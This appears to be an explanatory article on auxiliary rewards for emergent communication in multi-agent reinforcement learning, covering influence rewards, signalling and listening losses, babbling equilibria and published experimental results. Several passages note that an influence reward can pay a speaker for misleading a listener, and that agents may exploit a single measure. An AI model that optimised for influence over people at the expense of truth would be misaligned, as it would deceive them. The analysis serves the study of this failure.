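# Rewarding Speakers for Listener Accuracy or for Influence over the Listener

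## What does a learning speaker get rewarded for, and why is the task reward not enough?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs (agents) learn by trial and error. Each one acts, receives a numerical reward for the outcome, and shifts towards the choices that scored well. Designers often let agents send each other messages, because one agent can see something that another needs to know. The speaker sends a message, and the listener receives it and then acts. The simplest way to train the pair is to reward both for the outcome of the task, but not for the messages themselves. This often fails, so researchers add an auxiliary objective, which is an extra reward or loss (a score that training pushes down) that applies directly to the messages.

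Designers have to decide what the auxiliary objective rewards. It can reward a speaker for changing what the listener does, for sending messages that depend on what the speaker has seen, or for making the listener's beliefs more accurate. All three happen together in a good conversation, but a speaker can also change what the listener does without making its beliefs more accurate. A reward for influence may therefore reward the speaker for misleading the listener.

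### Symbols without meanings

The standard model is the signaling game, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis in 1969. In the version described by Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, the speaker observes a state of the world and picks a signal to send. The listener sees only the signal and picks an act. Both then receive a payoff that depends on the state and the act. The signals have no meaning at first, so any meaning has to come from repeated play.

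*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a minimal example. The world is in state A or B with equal chance, and both agents earn 1 if the listener's act matches the state and 0 if it does not. Without messages, they earn 0.5 on average. With two symbols, X and Y, they can earn 1 every time if the speaker sends X for A and Y for B and the listener reads them that way. The reverse code works just as well, so two separate training runs may well end up with incompatible languages. The payoff does not depend directly on the message, which game theorists call cheap talk.

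The feedback a speaker can learn from also depends on the type of channel. If the speaker sends a list of continuous numbers, designers can pass the listener's error signal straight back into the speaker, which in effect makes the two one large network. Discrete symbols prevent this. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020) explain in their survey, *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, that each agent in the basic discrete set-up then learns from the task reward alone and treats the other agent as part of its surroundings.

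### Why neither agent starts

Suppose neither agent has learned anything yet. The speaker sends X and Y at random, so hearing X tells the listener nothing, and it loses nothing by ignoring the channel. The listener, for its part, acts without regard to the message, so the speaker's reward is the same whatever it sends. Cope and McBurney (2024), in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem and write down both halves. For the listener, $P(z\mid m)=P(z)$: the probability of state $z$ given message $m$ is just the probability of $z$. For the speaker, the expected reward is

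$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a} U(a\mid z),$$

the payoff $U$ in state $z$ averaged over all the listener's possible acts $a$. The message $m$ appears nowhere in it.

In the A/B game, the task reward pushes the agents only weakly towards a code, even after they have drifted a little. Let $d$ be how much more often the speaker sends X in state A than in state B, and let $e$ be how much more often the listener picks A after X than after Y. The pair then succeeds with probability $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,d\,e$. If either number is zero, changing the other has no effect on the success rate. If both have reached 0.1, the success rate is 50.5%, and a learner has to detect that half-point gain in rewards that are almost as random as coin flips. *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication* has the same product of two differences and adds a penalty for each message. Early in training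 both differences change only by random walk, and the time they take to grow large enough to offset the penalty increases exponentially with the penalty. By then the agents have learned not to use the channel.

Game theorists call the outcome a babbling equilibrium, in which the speaker's messages carry no information, the listener ignores them, and neither agent gains by changing its behaviour alone. Garrido-Merchán interprets a run that ends with an unused channel as having converged properly, but to the wrong equilibrium. A wider channel or a better optimiser would not help, because nothing tips the pair towards one equilibrium over another.

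Babbling can persist even when the speaker starts to use the channel slightly. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019) point out in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that this can happen when the listener has a single best act without any messages. If state A has a 70% chance, for example, a listener that hears nothing useful should always pick A. Suppose the speaker now sends Y 60% of the time in state B and 40% of the time in state A. The message carries information, but after hearing Y the listener should still put only 39% on B. Its best act is still A, so the speaker gets no extra reward for signalling. With a symmetrical code like this one, the speaker has to send Y more than 70% of the time in B and less than 30% of the time in A before a sensible listener does anything different. Designers often add a bonus for random behaviour to keep agents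 exploring, and that bonus pulls the speaker back towards uniform noise.

The gap widens when the speaker could do something useful instead of talking. Cope and McBurney give the speaker an alternative action worth a fixed reward $u$. With $|\mathcal{Z}|$ equally likely states, the best pair that never communicates earns $u+1/|\mathcal{Z}|$. They prove that a greedy optimiser prefers a signalling speaker to this pair only if the listener's accuracy exceeds that sum. With two states and $u=0.3$, accuracy has to jump from 50% to over 80%. Smaller improvements don't beat silence, although a perfect code would earn 1, compared with 0.8 for silence.

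### How often it happens

Eccles and colleagues measured the failure in two tasks. In one, each agent saw a picture of a handwritten digit, the speaker sent one of 20 symbols, and the listener had to name the sum of the two digits. With the task reward alone, none of 50 runs learned to use the channel. Average reward stayed at 0.1, which is what a listener gets by guessing the speaker's digit. In the other, a longer task called Treasure Hunt, one agent could find a treasure but never reach it, and its partner could reach it but had to search tunnel by tunnel. There, 28% of runs beat the best of 50 runs without communication. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had earlier tested agents that learned from reward alone and did not share network weights. In one version of a riddle about prisoners and a light switch, they failed to beat agents with no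 channel.

Task reward is sometimes enough, though. Hu and colleagues cite a proof that in the game with two equally likely states, agents arrive at a perfect code if each picks options in proportion to the reward those options have earned so far. For larger games, they show that the same rule can settle on codes in which one signal stands for several states, and they draw one that reaches only 80% of the best possible efficiency. Lazaridou and Baroni report that neural networks trained only on game success have learned to point each other to the right one of two photographs.

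The strongest counterexample is in *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026). Its speaker learns from reward to describe a position on a line, and speaker and listener both want the listener's guess to be as close to that position as possible. All the simulations that began from babbling ended with at least 98% of the gain that full disclosure would bring. But the listener in that model doesn't have to learn, because it knows the speaker's current habits and always gives the best reply to them. Its guess can also be any number, so even a slight dependence of the messages on the position changes the guess. The model therefore lacks both obstacles in the A/B game with unequal odds, the ignorant listener and the threshold. I read the result as evidence that the trouble comes from two learners starting from scratch, with acts that only change in jumps, more than as a sign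 that the task reward is usually enough.

Language models, by contrast, already share English with their listeners, so they don't have to invent a code. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to look beyond the task reward. A team that exchanges many messages gets only one final outcome, which provides little feedback on how useful any single message was.

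### Putting numbers on a belief

A listener's belief is the set of probabilities it gives to the possible states. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, and a forecaster announces "rain" and "dry" equally often and is right three times in four. If the forecaster announces "rain", your belief in rain rises to 75%.

Entropy measures how unsure a belief $p$ is: $H(p)=-\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s)$. Yours was 1 bit before the forecast and is 0.81 bits after it. The KL divergence measures how far a new belief $p$ lies from an old one $q$:

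$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\log_2\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}.$$

Here it comes to 0.19 bits. It is zero when the message leaves the belief where it was, and never negative.

Mutual information is the average number of bits you learn about one variable by observing another, $I(S;M)=H(S)-H(S\mid M)$, where $S$ is the state and $M$ the message. For a listener who interprets messages correctly, it equals the KL divergence between the belief after the message and the belief before it, averaged over messages. This forecaster provides 0.19 bits a day, while a perfect one would provide 1 bit and one who tosses a coin would provide none.

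The log score is the logarithm of the probability you gave to what happened. If it rains, you score $\log_2 0.75=-0.42$; if it stays dry, $\log_2 0.25=-2$. Surprisal is the negative of the log score, so a dry day has a surprisal of 2 bits, compared with 1 bit if you had heard no forecast. The log score depends on tomorrow's weather, whereas the KL divergence is 0.19 bits whether or not it rains. Mutual information describes the forecaster's long-run record, so it can't be used to penalize a single bad forecast.

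### Behaviour, information and truth

A message can change what somebody does, carry information, or be literally true, and it can do any one of these without the other two. Suppose a prankster at a bus stop tells every newcomer, every night, that the last bus has gone. Tonight the bus is still to come, and a newcomer takes a taxi. The remark changed the newcomer's behaviour, but it was false, and it carried no information because the prankster makes it whether or not the bus has gone. A regular at the same stop always mixes up "late" and "on time". When she announces that the number 12 is late, anyone who knows her habit learns that it is on time. Her remark is false but informative, and it doesn't affect what people waiting for the number 40 do. Then a child reads out the sign that says buses stop here. This is true, but everybody already knew it, so it carries no information and changes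 nobody's behaviour.

Researchers have found the same splits in trained agents. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) define positive signalling as sending messages that depend statistically on what the speaker observed or does next, and positive listening as changing behaviour in response to messages. In simple matrix games, they trained agents whose messages predicted the sender's next action, but the other agent ignored them. Calvano and colleagues describe a code in which the speaker sends one symbol for both ends of the line and another for everything between. The symbols convey different information, but the listener's best guess after either one is the midpoint, so its action never changes.

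Telling the truth can also conflict with making the listener accurate. In Chen and colleagues' task, agents pool ratings to find the best of several options. A true report that the best option rates poorly on one attribute can temporarily lower a teammate's confidence in that option, while an invented rating can happen to raise it. In addition, a message can be literally true or false only if its words have settled meanings. In the A/B game, X and Y are neither true nor false until the agents have a convention, whereas a language model's "yes" is one or the other from the start.

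### The left/right example

We can work all of this out by hand in a small example. The state is left or right, with equal chance. The speaker sees the state and says "left" or "right". The listener does not see the state, and at first gives each side a 50% probability. The listener trusts the speaker, so after hearing the message it gives 90% to the side the speaker named and 10% to the other.

The 90% is the listener's habit and doesn't measure how often the speaker tells the truth. It would be the correct belief if the speaker named the true side nine times in ten, but the speaker could also always tell the truth, always name the wrong side, or say "left" every time. A fixed listener keeps trusting at 90% in every case, while an adapting listener learns from the results and may come to discount the speaker or read its words in reverse.

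### Four auxiliary objectives

Designers usually add an auxiliary objective as a weighted term. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) write the speaker's reward as $r=\alpha e+\beta c$, where $e$ is the task reward, $c$ is the additional reward, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. Their $c$ is an influence reward, a KL divergence between the listener's action probabilities with the message and without it. Eccles and colleagues add a positive signalling loss for the speaker and a positive listening loss for the listener, so that each agent gives the other a reason to start communicating. Chen and colleagues use a listener-accuracy reward equal to the fall in teammates' surprisal at the correct answer, so a report that raises one teammate's probability for the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 earns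 one bit.

| Auxiliary objective | Who receives it | What it measures | Does it refer to the truth? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence reward (Jaques and colleagues) | Speaker | How far the message shifts the listener's action probabilities | No |
| Positive signalling loss (Eccles and colleagues) | Speaker | How much the messages depend on what the speaker has observed | Only to the speaker's observations; any consistent code will do, including a reversed one |
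| Positive listening loss (Eccles and colleagues) | Listener | How much the listener's actions depend on the messages | No |
| Listener-accuracy reward (Chen and colleagues) | Speaker | How much closer the message brings the listener's belief to the true state | Yes |

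## How does a reward for influencing the listener work?

To compute an influence reward, designers need to know how the listener would have acted if it had heard a different message. They can't observe this directly, but because the listener is a neural network, they can rerun it in the same situation with another message and see what it does. Jaques and colleagues based their reward on such reruns.

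### Computing the reward

Suppose the speaker has sent a message $m$ and the listener is about to choose an action $a$. Let $s$ stand for everything else the listener has to go on, meaning what it sees now and what it remembers. The calculation has four steps:

1. Read off the probability that the listener's network gives to each action after the real message, $p(a\mid m,s)$.
2. Replace $m$ with another message $m'$ that the speaker could have sent, leave $s$ exactly as it was, and read off the probabilities again. Repeat this for other messages.
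3. Average the results, weighting each message by how likely it was. This gives the listener's baseline policy, which describes how it would act if it took no notice of this speaker.
4. Pay the speaker the KL divergence between the listener's actual policy and its baseline policy.

In symbols, the baseline and the reward are

$$p(a\mid s)=\sum_{m'}p(a\mid m',s)\,p(m'\mid s),\qquad c=D_{KL}\big[\,p(a\mid m,s)\,\|\,p(a\mid s)\,\big].$$

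If there are several listeners, the speaker's reward is the sum over all of them. Because $s$ stays fixed, the reward measures the effect of this message on this listener at this moment, not the average effect of such messages.

In the left/right example, suppose the listener goes to each side with the probability it assigns to that side. After "left" it goes left 90% of the time, and after "right" it goes left 10% of the time. If the speaker uses the two words equally often, the baseline is 50/50 and either word earns the speaker 0.53 bits. The calculation doesn't use the true state, so the speaker earns the same reward for naming the wrong side.

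The reward also depends on how often the speaker uses each word. If it says "left" nine times in ten, the baseline moves to 82% left. Each "left" then earns only 0.04 bits, while the rarer "right" earns 1.79 bits, for an average of 0.21 bits. A speaker that always says "left" earns nothing, because the listener's policy then equals its baseline.

### Why the average reward is a mutual information

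To find what the speaker earns on average, weight each message's reward by how often the speaker sends it:

$$\sum_m p(m\mid s)\sum_a p(a\mid m,s)\log_2\frac{p(a\mid m,s)}{p(a\mid s)}=\sum_{m,a}p(m,a\mid s)\log_2\frac{p(m,a\mid s)}{p(m\mid s)\,p(a\mid s)}.$$

The two sides are equal because $p(m\mid s)\,p(a\mid m,s)$ is the joint probability of the message and the action, $p(m,a\mid s)$. The right-hand side is the definition of the mutual information between the message and the listener's action in situation $s$. In the weather forecaster example, the mutual information was between the message and the weather.

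The same quantity equals $H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid M,s)$, which in the left/right example is 1 bit minus 0.47 bits. The speaker's reward is therefore highest when the listener's actions vary a lot but can be predicted closely from the message.

Designers could use mutual information as the reward, but it is a single number for the whole set of messages. Jaques and colleagues expected agents to learn more easily from a separate reward for each message, because a speaker can then tell which of its messages had an effect. They also tried other measures of the difference between the two policies, and the results did not depend much on which one they used.

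The weights in step 3 are the probabilities of each message given the listener's situation, not the speaker's. An honest speaker that sees "left" always says "left", so if the weights were its own probabilities, the baseline would equal the listener's actual policy and the speaker would earn nothing for a perfect code. Given the listener's situation, both words were equally likely, so the reward is 0.53 bits.

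Researchers had already used a similar quantity, *empowerment*, to measure a single agent's control over its surroundings. It is the largest amount of information that the agent's actions can carry about the future state of those surroundings. Jaques and colleagues describe their reward as a social form of empowerment, which measures control over another agent's behaviour.

The influence reward only partly solves the problem of getting two agents to start communicating. In the A/B game, the task reward depends on the product of $d$, how closely the speaker's symbols follow the state, and $e$, how differently the listener reacts to them. The influence reward depends on $e$ and on how evenly the speaker uses its two symbols, but not on $d$. With $e=0.1$ it is at most 0.007 bits, and with $e=0$ it is zero. The speaker gets some feedback before its messages mean anything if the listener happens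 to react to them, but it could get the full influence reward by sending X and Y at random. Only the task reward, or a listener that learns to react only to useful messages, can push the speaker towards messages that follow the state. One later experiment found no gain from the influence reward.

### A learned model of other agents

The re-runs require access to the listener's network. In their first two experiments, Jaques and colleagues gave the training program access to every agent's policy. This is easy in a simulation but unrealistic if each agent trains independently.

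In the third experiment, each agent had its own *model of other agents* instead. This is an extra set of layers in the agent's network that predicts the others' next actions from their previous actions and what the agent can see. Training lowers the surprisal of the actions the others actually took. To compute its reward, the agent runs the four steps on this model. It goes through the actions it could have taken, predicts how the others would have responded to each, and compares those predictions with its prediction for the action it did take.

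If the model predicts poorly, the reward is noisy, and an agent may be rewarded for influence that exists only in its model. To limit this, the designers gave the reward only when the other agent was in view, since predictions about visible agents are better. They accepted that this might teach agents to stay close to each other. The third experiment had no message channel, and the agents influenced each other only through visible actions, so none of the three experiments tested a speaker that computes the influence of its messages from a learned model.

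### Cleanup and Harvest

Jaques and colleagues tested the reward in two games where an agent can gain in the short run by acting in ways that hurt the group. Five agents move around a grid and earn 1 point for each apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, so if agents pick too quickly, the apples stop growing back. An agent can also give up 1 point to make another agent lose 50. Each agent learned from images of the game to increase its own reward, and the agents did not share network weights.

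The first test of the reward used a simpler game. One agent was trapped in a box, and the other could either open the box or go on eating apples. An agent trained without the influence reward never opened the box. With the reward, the agent opened it in 88% of runs, because freeing the other agent changed what that agent did next.

The main experiments compared agents rewarded for influence with a standard learning algorithm (A3C) and with agents that had the same network but no influence reward. For each type, the researchers tried random training settings and reported the results of the best setting over five random seeds. They also listed scores for inequity aversion, an earlier method by Hughes and colleagues that penalizes agents when their rewards differ too much from those of the group.

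| Agents | Final collective reward, Cleanup | Final collective reward, Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learner (A3C) | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence through visible actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence through messages | 166 | 951 |
| Influence computed with a model of other agents | 392 | 588 |

All three versions beat the standard learner in both games, and influence through messages nearly doubled that learner's score. Compared with inequity aversion, the versions with visible actions and with messages did better in Harvest and worse in Cleanup, while the version with a learned model did the opposite. Inequity-averse agents have the advantage of seeing each other's rewards. The fairest comparison for messages is with agents that had the same channel but learned to use it from the task reward alone. These agents appear in the learning curves but not in the table,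 and the influence-rewarded agents did significantly better than them for most of training in both games.

Total reward is not always a good measure of cooperation. In Harvest it goes up when one agent never learns to pick apples, because the others then have less competition. The researchers discarded runs in which this happened. They also recomputed the scores with a penalty for unequal rewards, and the influence-rewarded agents still scored higher. They tried rewarding agents directly for the others' apples as well, which raised the total, but the agents shared it very unevenly. In Cleanup, every solution of this kind that scored more than 20 points left at least one agent with no gain.

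In the first experiment, which had no message channel, one agent used its movements as a code. It walked when it was going for an apple and otherwise stood still. When it set off, a second agent that couldn't see the apple became more likely to head the same way. The code was reliable partly because the first agent was trying to get the apple. An agent loses nothing by sending an arbitrary symbol, so the symbol has no such tie to the facts.

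### Messages the listener is free to ignore

In the second experiment, each agent sent one symbol at every timestep, and the other agents received it one step later. Agents chose from nine symbols in the best Cleanup setting and seven in the best Harvest setting. The network had one output that chose the agent's actions, trained only on the task reward, and another that chose its messages, trained on $\alpha e+\beta c$, the weighted sum of the task reward and the influence reward.

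In Cleanup, the best setting had $\alpha=0$, so the message policy received no task reward, yet the channel still helped the agents earn more reward. Jaques and colleagues conclude that influence alone can be enough to train a useful message policy. In Harvest, however, the best setting kept the task reward at full weight, so the Cleanup result doesn't show that designers can generally leave it out.

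The researchers reason that a speaker can gain influence through messages only by sending something useful. They concede that an agent can use its actions to influence another without cooperating, for instance by standing in a narrow passage and forcing the other to take a detour. Messages are different, they argue, because nothing compels the listener to act on them, so it can ignore one that contains nothing of value. The listener also learns how to act only from its own task reward, so training will teach it to react to a message only if doing so brings in more reward.

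One of several measurements supporting the argument is how consistently a speaker pairs each symbol with one of its own actions, such as cleaning the river. Speakers rewarded for influence were more consistent than speakers that learned from the task reward. This shows that their symbols carried information about what they were doing, but not that listeners needed the information.

Another measure is the mutual information between a speaker's symbol and the listener's next action. It was close to zero without the influence reward, and with the reward it was high only at moments when influence was at or above its mean. This finding is weaker than it looks, because the influence reward is the divergence whose average is this mutual information, so selecting the moments with the most influence practically guarantees a high value.

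Influence also rose above its mean in fewer than 10% of timesteps. Jaques and colleagues interpret this as listeners paying attention only when a message is worth acting on, but the same pattern would also appear if listeners reacted strongly to a few symbols for no good reason.

The most direct evidence that listening helps is that agents influenced more by messages also earned more task reward. Across 100 combinations of settings and seeds, the correlation was .67 in Cleanup and .34 in Harvest, so influence statistically accounts for about 45% and 12% of the variation in reward, respectively. If messages regularly misled listeners, you would expect a negative correlation. But some training settings may produce agents that both play better and react more to messages, and the correlation can't distinguish this from a benefit of listening.

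Jaques and colleagues argue that because their agents meet repeatedly, a speaker that sends unreliable messages loses its influence over time and has nothing to gain from lying. They say that this may not hold in one-shot encounters, where the listener has no chance to learn whom to distrust. The argument also doesn't cover a fixed listener, such as one in the left/right example that keeps trusting the speaker at 90%. Even with an adapting listener, it depends on the listener learning to stop reacting before the speaker has collected much reward.

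### Later influence rewards

The closest successor with an explicit message channel is *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025), which compares three rewards for a speaker. The first is the influence reward described above. The second multiplies the influence by the reward the listener goes on to receive, so the speaker gets more for influencing a listener that then does well. The third measures how much the message raises the listener's own estimate of its future reward.

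In Kölle and colleagues' task, four agents could either consume a stored item for 1 point or "explore". Exploring gave no immediate points but gradually raised production for everybody, and it was certain to succeed only if at least two agents did it together. All the influence-rewarded agents also received a curiosity bonus for reaching unfamiliar states. They scored higher than agents with only the curiosity bonus, which scored higher than standard learners. Multiplying influence by the listener's reward gave the highest total and the most stable results, while plain influence led to the most exploring. The researchers used three seeds and one small task. They also describe no group that had the message channel without an influence reward, so the channel itself may explain part of the gain.

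Unlike the original, their baseline policy is built only from the messages the speaker did not send, with equal weight on each. The average reward is therefore no longer a mutual information. In the left/right example, a speaker that always says "left" would earn about 2.5 bits each time instead of nothing, because the baseline would be the listener's reaction to "right". The listener never hears "right", so its training never corrects that reaction.

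*Wanting to be Understood* (2025) rewards each agent both for influencing the other and for being influenced. The first reward is the mutual information between the agent's own actions and what the other agent then observes, and the second is the mutual information between what the agent observes of the other and its own next actions. Jaques and colleagues had tried something similar in their first experiment, where the best setting also rewarded the influenced agents in Cleanup but not in Harvest. Rewarding a listener for being influenced gives it a reason to react before the messages are useful, which could help to end babbling. It also removes a premise of the argument above, since the listener no longer learns from its task reward alone and loses some reward by ignoring the speaker.

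Other researchers have rewarded agents for influencing their surroundings instead of other agents. Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the idea that agents often spread their influence too thinly. In one of their tasks, two agents have to push the same box to a wall, and one agent pushing alone hardly moves it. The method compares how much each part of the state changes after the agents' joint action with how much it would change if one of them acted at random. It gives extra weight to parts that rarely change, such as the position of a box, and to parts that the agents have already been influencing together. The full method solved the task, while the four rival methods and both partial versions failed. The agents have no message channel, but the result shows that how well an influence reward works can depend heavily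 on what the designers choose to measure influence over.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) have each agent maximize control over its own future, with no reward for influencing others. Each agent treats the others' actions as interference. The researchers tested this on two pendulums joined by an elastic cord. A much stronger pendulum tended to hold itself upright and keep the weaker one from rising, while pendulums of similar strength could both end up upright. In a simulated flock of 125 agents, the usual rules lead all the agents to move in one direction, but agents that maximized their own control split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

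Shah and colleagues also let one agent maximize how much control a second agent has over the second agent's own future. With this help from its partner, a pendulum too weak to right itself alone could reach the upright position. An influence reward instead encourages an agent to gain control over the other agent.

Rewards based on mutual information share a weakness that Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, calls "camping on a toy": an agent can keep collecting reward from one thing that it controls well and never do anything else. Belikov warns that this can happen with a message channel, where agents may earn their reward by exchanging arbitrary messages that lead to no useful collective behaviour. He suggests making energy scarce so that agents can't keep doing this. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026)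 applies the influence reward to language models and takes the speaker's goal into account, rewarding a message when the other players' later decisions move in the direction that the speaker intended.

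## How do losses that make speakers signal and listeners listen work?

An influence reward rewards the speaker when the listener reacts, but an untrained listener barely reacts. Eccles and colleagues instead encouraged both agents to start using the channel by adding a positive signalling loss for the speaker and a positive listening loss for the listener. Lowe and colleagues had proposed the ideas of positive signalling and positive listening to check whether trained agents communicate at all.

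### Signalling without listening

In the formal definition that Lowe and colleagues give, an agent shows positive listening if there is some message $m$ from another agent for which

$$\|\pi(o,\mathbf 0)-\pi(o,m)\|_\tau>0.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $o$ is what it observes, $\mathbf 0$ is a blank message, and the distance is between the courses of events the agent's behaviour would lead to in the two cases. They concede that this definition and the one for positive signalling are very loose, and that most agents with a communication channel meet them to some degree. They surveyed the measures other researchers were using and found only one designed to detect listening.

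In their experiment, two agents played a matrix game, in which a table gives each agent's payoff for every pair of actions. Both agents saw both payoff tables, took turns sending a symbol, then acted at the same time. The agents' interests only partly overlapped. When the payoffs stayed the same in every round, the agents never learned to communicate. When each round had new random payoffs, the messages began to predict the sender's next action, as measured by *speaker consistency*, the mutual information between an agent's message and its next action.

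It looked as if the agents were announcing their plans. To check, the researchers trained more agents and replaced every message with a random symbol before any agent received it. The original messages still predicted the sender's actions about as well as before. The table gives speaker consistency in nats (1 bit is 0.69 nats) for games with two, four and eight actions per agent.

| Training condition | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
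|---|---|---|---|
| Normal channel | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Every received message replaced at random | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The last two rows point to the cause. Each agent had a single network with one output for actions and another for messages. For the agent to choose good actions, the network's shared layers have to distinguish games where one action is best from games where another is. The message output uses the same layers, so its symbols tend to differ between those games too, even without training. The correlation almost disappeared when actions and messages had separate networks.

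Scrambling the messages also made almost no difference to the agents' reward, which averaged 1.43 with a working channel and 1.42 without one in the smallest games. The payoff tables already showed what the other agent was likely to do, and a network trained to predict its action did about as well without the message. The game is therefore poorly suited to finding useful communication, since neither agent knew anything that the other needed. Lowe and colleagues claim only that this failure can happen whenever messages and actions come from shared layers, which is a standard design, and not that it is common.

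### Changing the message to see what the listener does

The only existing measure of listening was the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action, calculated across many games. This measure can be zero even when the listener uses every message. Suppose the speaker always announces its action truthfully and the listener always picks the best reply. In some games the best reply to "I'll take action 1" is action 1, and in others it is action 2. Over all the games, the listener takes each action half the time after either announcement, so the mutual information is zero.

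Lowe and colleagues proposed a measure called the causal influence of communication. Like the influence reward, it involves rerunning the listener with other messages while keeping everything else the same. It is the mutual information between symbol and action within a single game, with its payoffs fixed, averaged over many games. They developed it while Jaques and colleagues were developing their reward.

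Mutual information should be zero when the message has no effect, but the scores Lowe and colleagues report have a floor equal to the natural logarithm of the number of symbols. With two actions and four symbols, the floor is 1.386, and the agents averaged 1.408. With eight actions, the average equalled the floor to three decimal places. The score was within 2% of the floor in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest.

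They also warn against a simpler test, switching off the channel after training to see whether performance drops. Neural networks often fail on inputs unlike those they trained on, so blank messages can harm an agent that never used the channel. Training a second pair from scratch without a channel is a better test. They advise using several measures, since agents may be able to exploit any single one. This matters more when a measure becomes a training objective. If training directly increases speaker consistency, a high score no longer shows that the agents are communicating, and designers have to look at the task reward or change the messages.

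### The signalling loss

Eccles and colleagues begin with the mutual information between the speaker's message $m$ and its history $x$, which covers everything it has seen, done and heard in the episode:

$$I(m;x)=H(m)-H(m\mid x).$$

The first term is high when the speaker uses all its symbols about equally often overall. The second is low when the speaker's history determines which symbol it sends. The training program computes the second term from the speaker's message probabilities at each step, and estimates the first by averaging those probabilities over a batch of episodes.

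Simply maximising this quantity gave poor solutions, and Eccles and colleagues suspect two causes. First, the speakers that maximise it send one symbol with certainty in each situation, where the slope of the entropy term is infinite, so training becomes erratic as it nears the maximum. Second, a speaker may get stuck with whichever symbol it happened to favour early on. Suppose a speaker with two symbols sends X 95% of the time in some situation but would do better with Y. To switch, it has to pass through 50/50, where its entropy is 1 bit, and an objective that lowers entropy pushes it back towards X until it has crossed that point.

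Their solution was to give the second term a target instead of pushing it to zero:

$$L_{ps}=-\lambda H(\bar\pi)+\big(H(m\mid x)-H_{\text{target}}\big)^2,$$

averaged over situations, where $\bar\pi$ is the speaker's average message policy and $\lambda$ is a weight. They typically set the target at about half the maximum possible entropy and found that the exact value mattered little. In the two tasks below they list targets of 1.0 nat for 20 symbols and 0.8 nats for five. Both are above 0.69 nats, and with three or more symbols a speaker can then move from one code to another without its entropy leaving the target. A channel with only two symbols doesn't gain this advantage from a target at half the maximum. Only 89/11 and 11/89 splits meet a target of 0.5 bits, and the way from one to the other still leads through 50/50.

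In the left/right example, with $\lambda=1$ and a target of 0.5 bits, five possible speakers get these losses (lower is better):

| Speaker | $H(m)$ | $H(m\mid x)$ | Mutual information | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the true side | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Always names the wrong side | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.75 |
| Names the true side 89% of the time | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Picks a word at random | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.75 |
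| Always says "left" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

An honest speaker and a consistent liar get the same score, since the loss depends only on how closely the words follow the state. With this target, the speaker that scores best on the loss is right only 89% of the time, and a perfect speaker scores no better than one that babbles. The loss moves a speaker away from babbling, but the task reward has to remove the remaining noise. The target conflicts less with accuracy when the speaker has more symbols than things to report. With 20 symbols for ten digits, it can use two synonyms for each digit, which keeps its entropy at 0.69 nats without making any message ambiguous.

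### The listening loss

The positive listening loss compares two runs of the listener's network. In one, the network gets the listener's full history $x$. In the other it gets $x'$, the same history with zeros in place of everything the speaker has sent. Training then applies two losses. A fitting loss adjusts the run without messages until it predicts the listener's actual policy as well as it can, so it comes to represent what the listener does on average over the messages it might have heard. The listening loss pushes the run with messages away from that average:

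$$L_{pl}=-\sum_a\big|\pi(a\mid x)-\bar\pi(a\mid x')\big|.$$

In the left/right example, the average is 50/50, so a listener that follows the speaker with 90% probability differs from it by $0.4+0.4=0.8$, out of a maximum of 1. A listener that reads the words in reverse also scores 0.8. Eccles and colleagues used the absolute difference instead of the KL divergence, which the influence reward uses, because they found that it made training more stable.

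The fitting step stops the loss from rewarding listeners that meet the definition of positive listening but learn nothing from which word the speaker chose. For example, a listener could go left whenever it hears any message and right in silence. It meets the definition because it behaves differently than it would with a blank message. After fitting, the run without messages also predicts "left", so the difference is zero and the listener gets no credit. In the digit task below, leaving out the fitting loss gave worse results. Cope and Schoots (2021), in *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods*, address the same weakness by changing the definition. They call positive listening a relatively weak demand and propose "positive listening with sensitivity $s$", which requires the listener's response to differ from its response to at least $s$ other messages.

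The listening loss removes the speaker's earlier messages from the history as well as the latest one. When Eccles and colleagues removed only the latest message, they found no improvement, with or without the signalling loss, probably because speakers often repeat themselves. If a speaker has sent the same symbol for the last ten steps, a listener with a memory will behave much the same whether or not it hears the eleventh.

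### Adding two digits

In the first test, the listener had to name the sum of its own digit and the speaker's. Eccles and colleagues ran each condition 50 times and counted a run as successful if its final reward was above 0.2, twice what a pair can earn without communicating.

| Added objective | Share of runs that learned to communicate | Final reward in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | – |
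| Influence reward | 0.00 | – |
| Positive listening loss | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Positive signalling loss | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Both losses | 1.00 | 0.98 |

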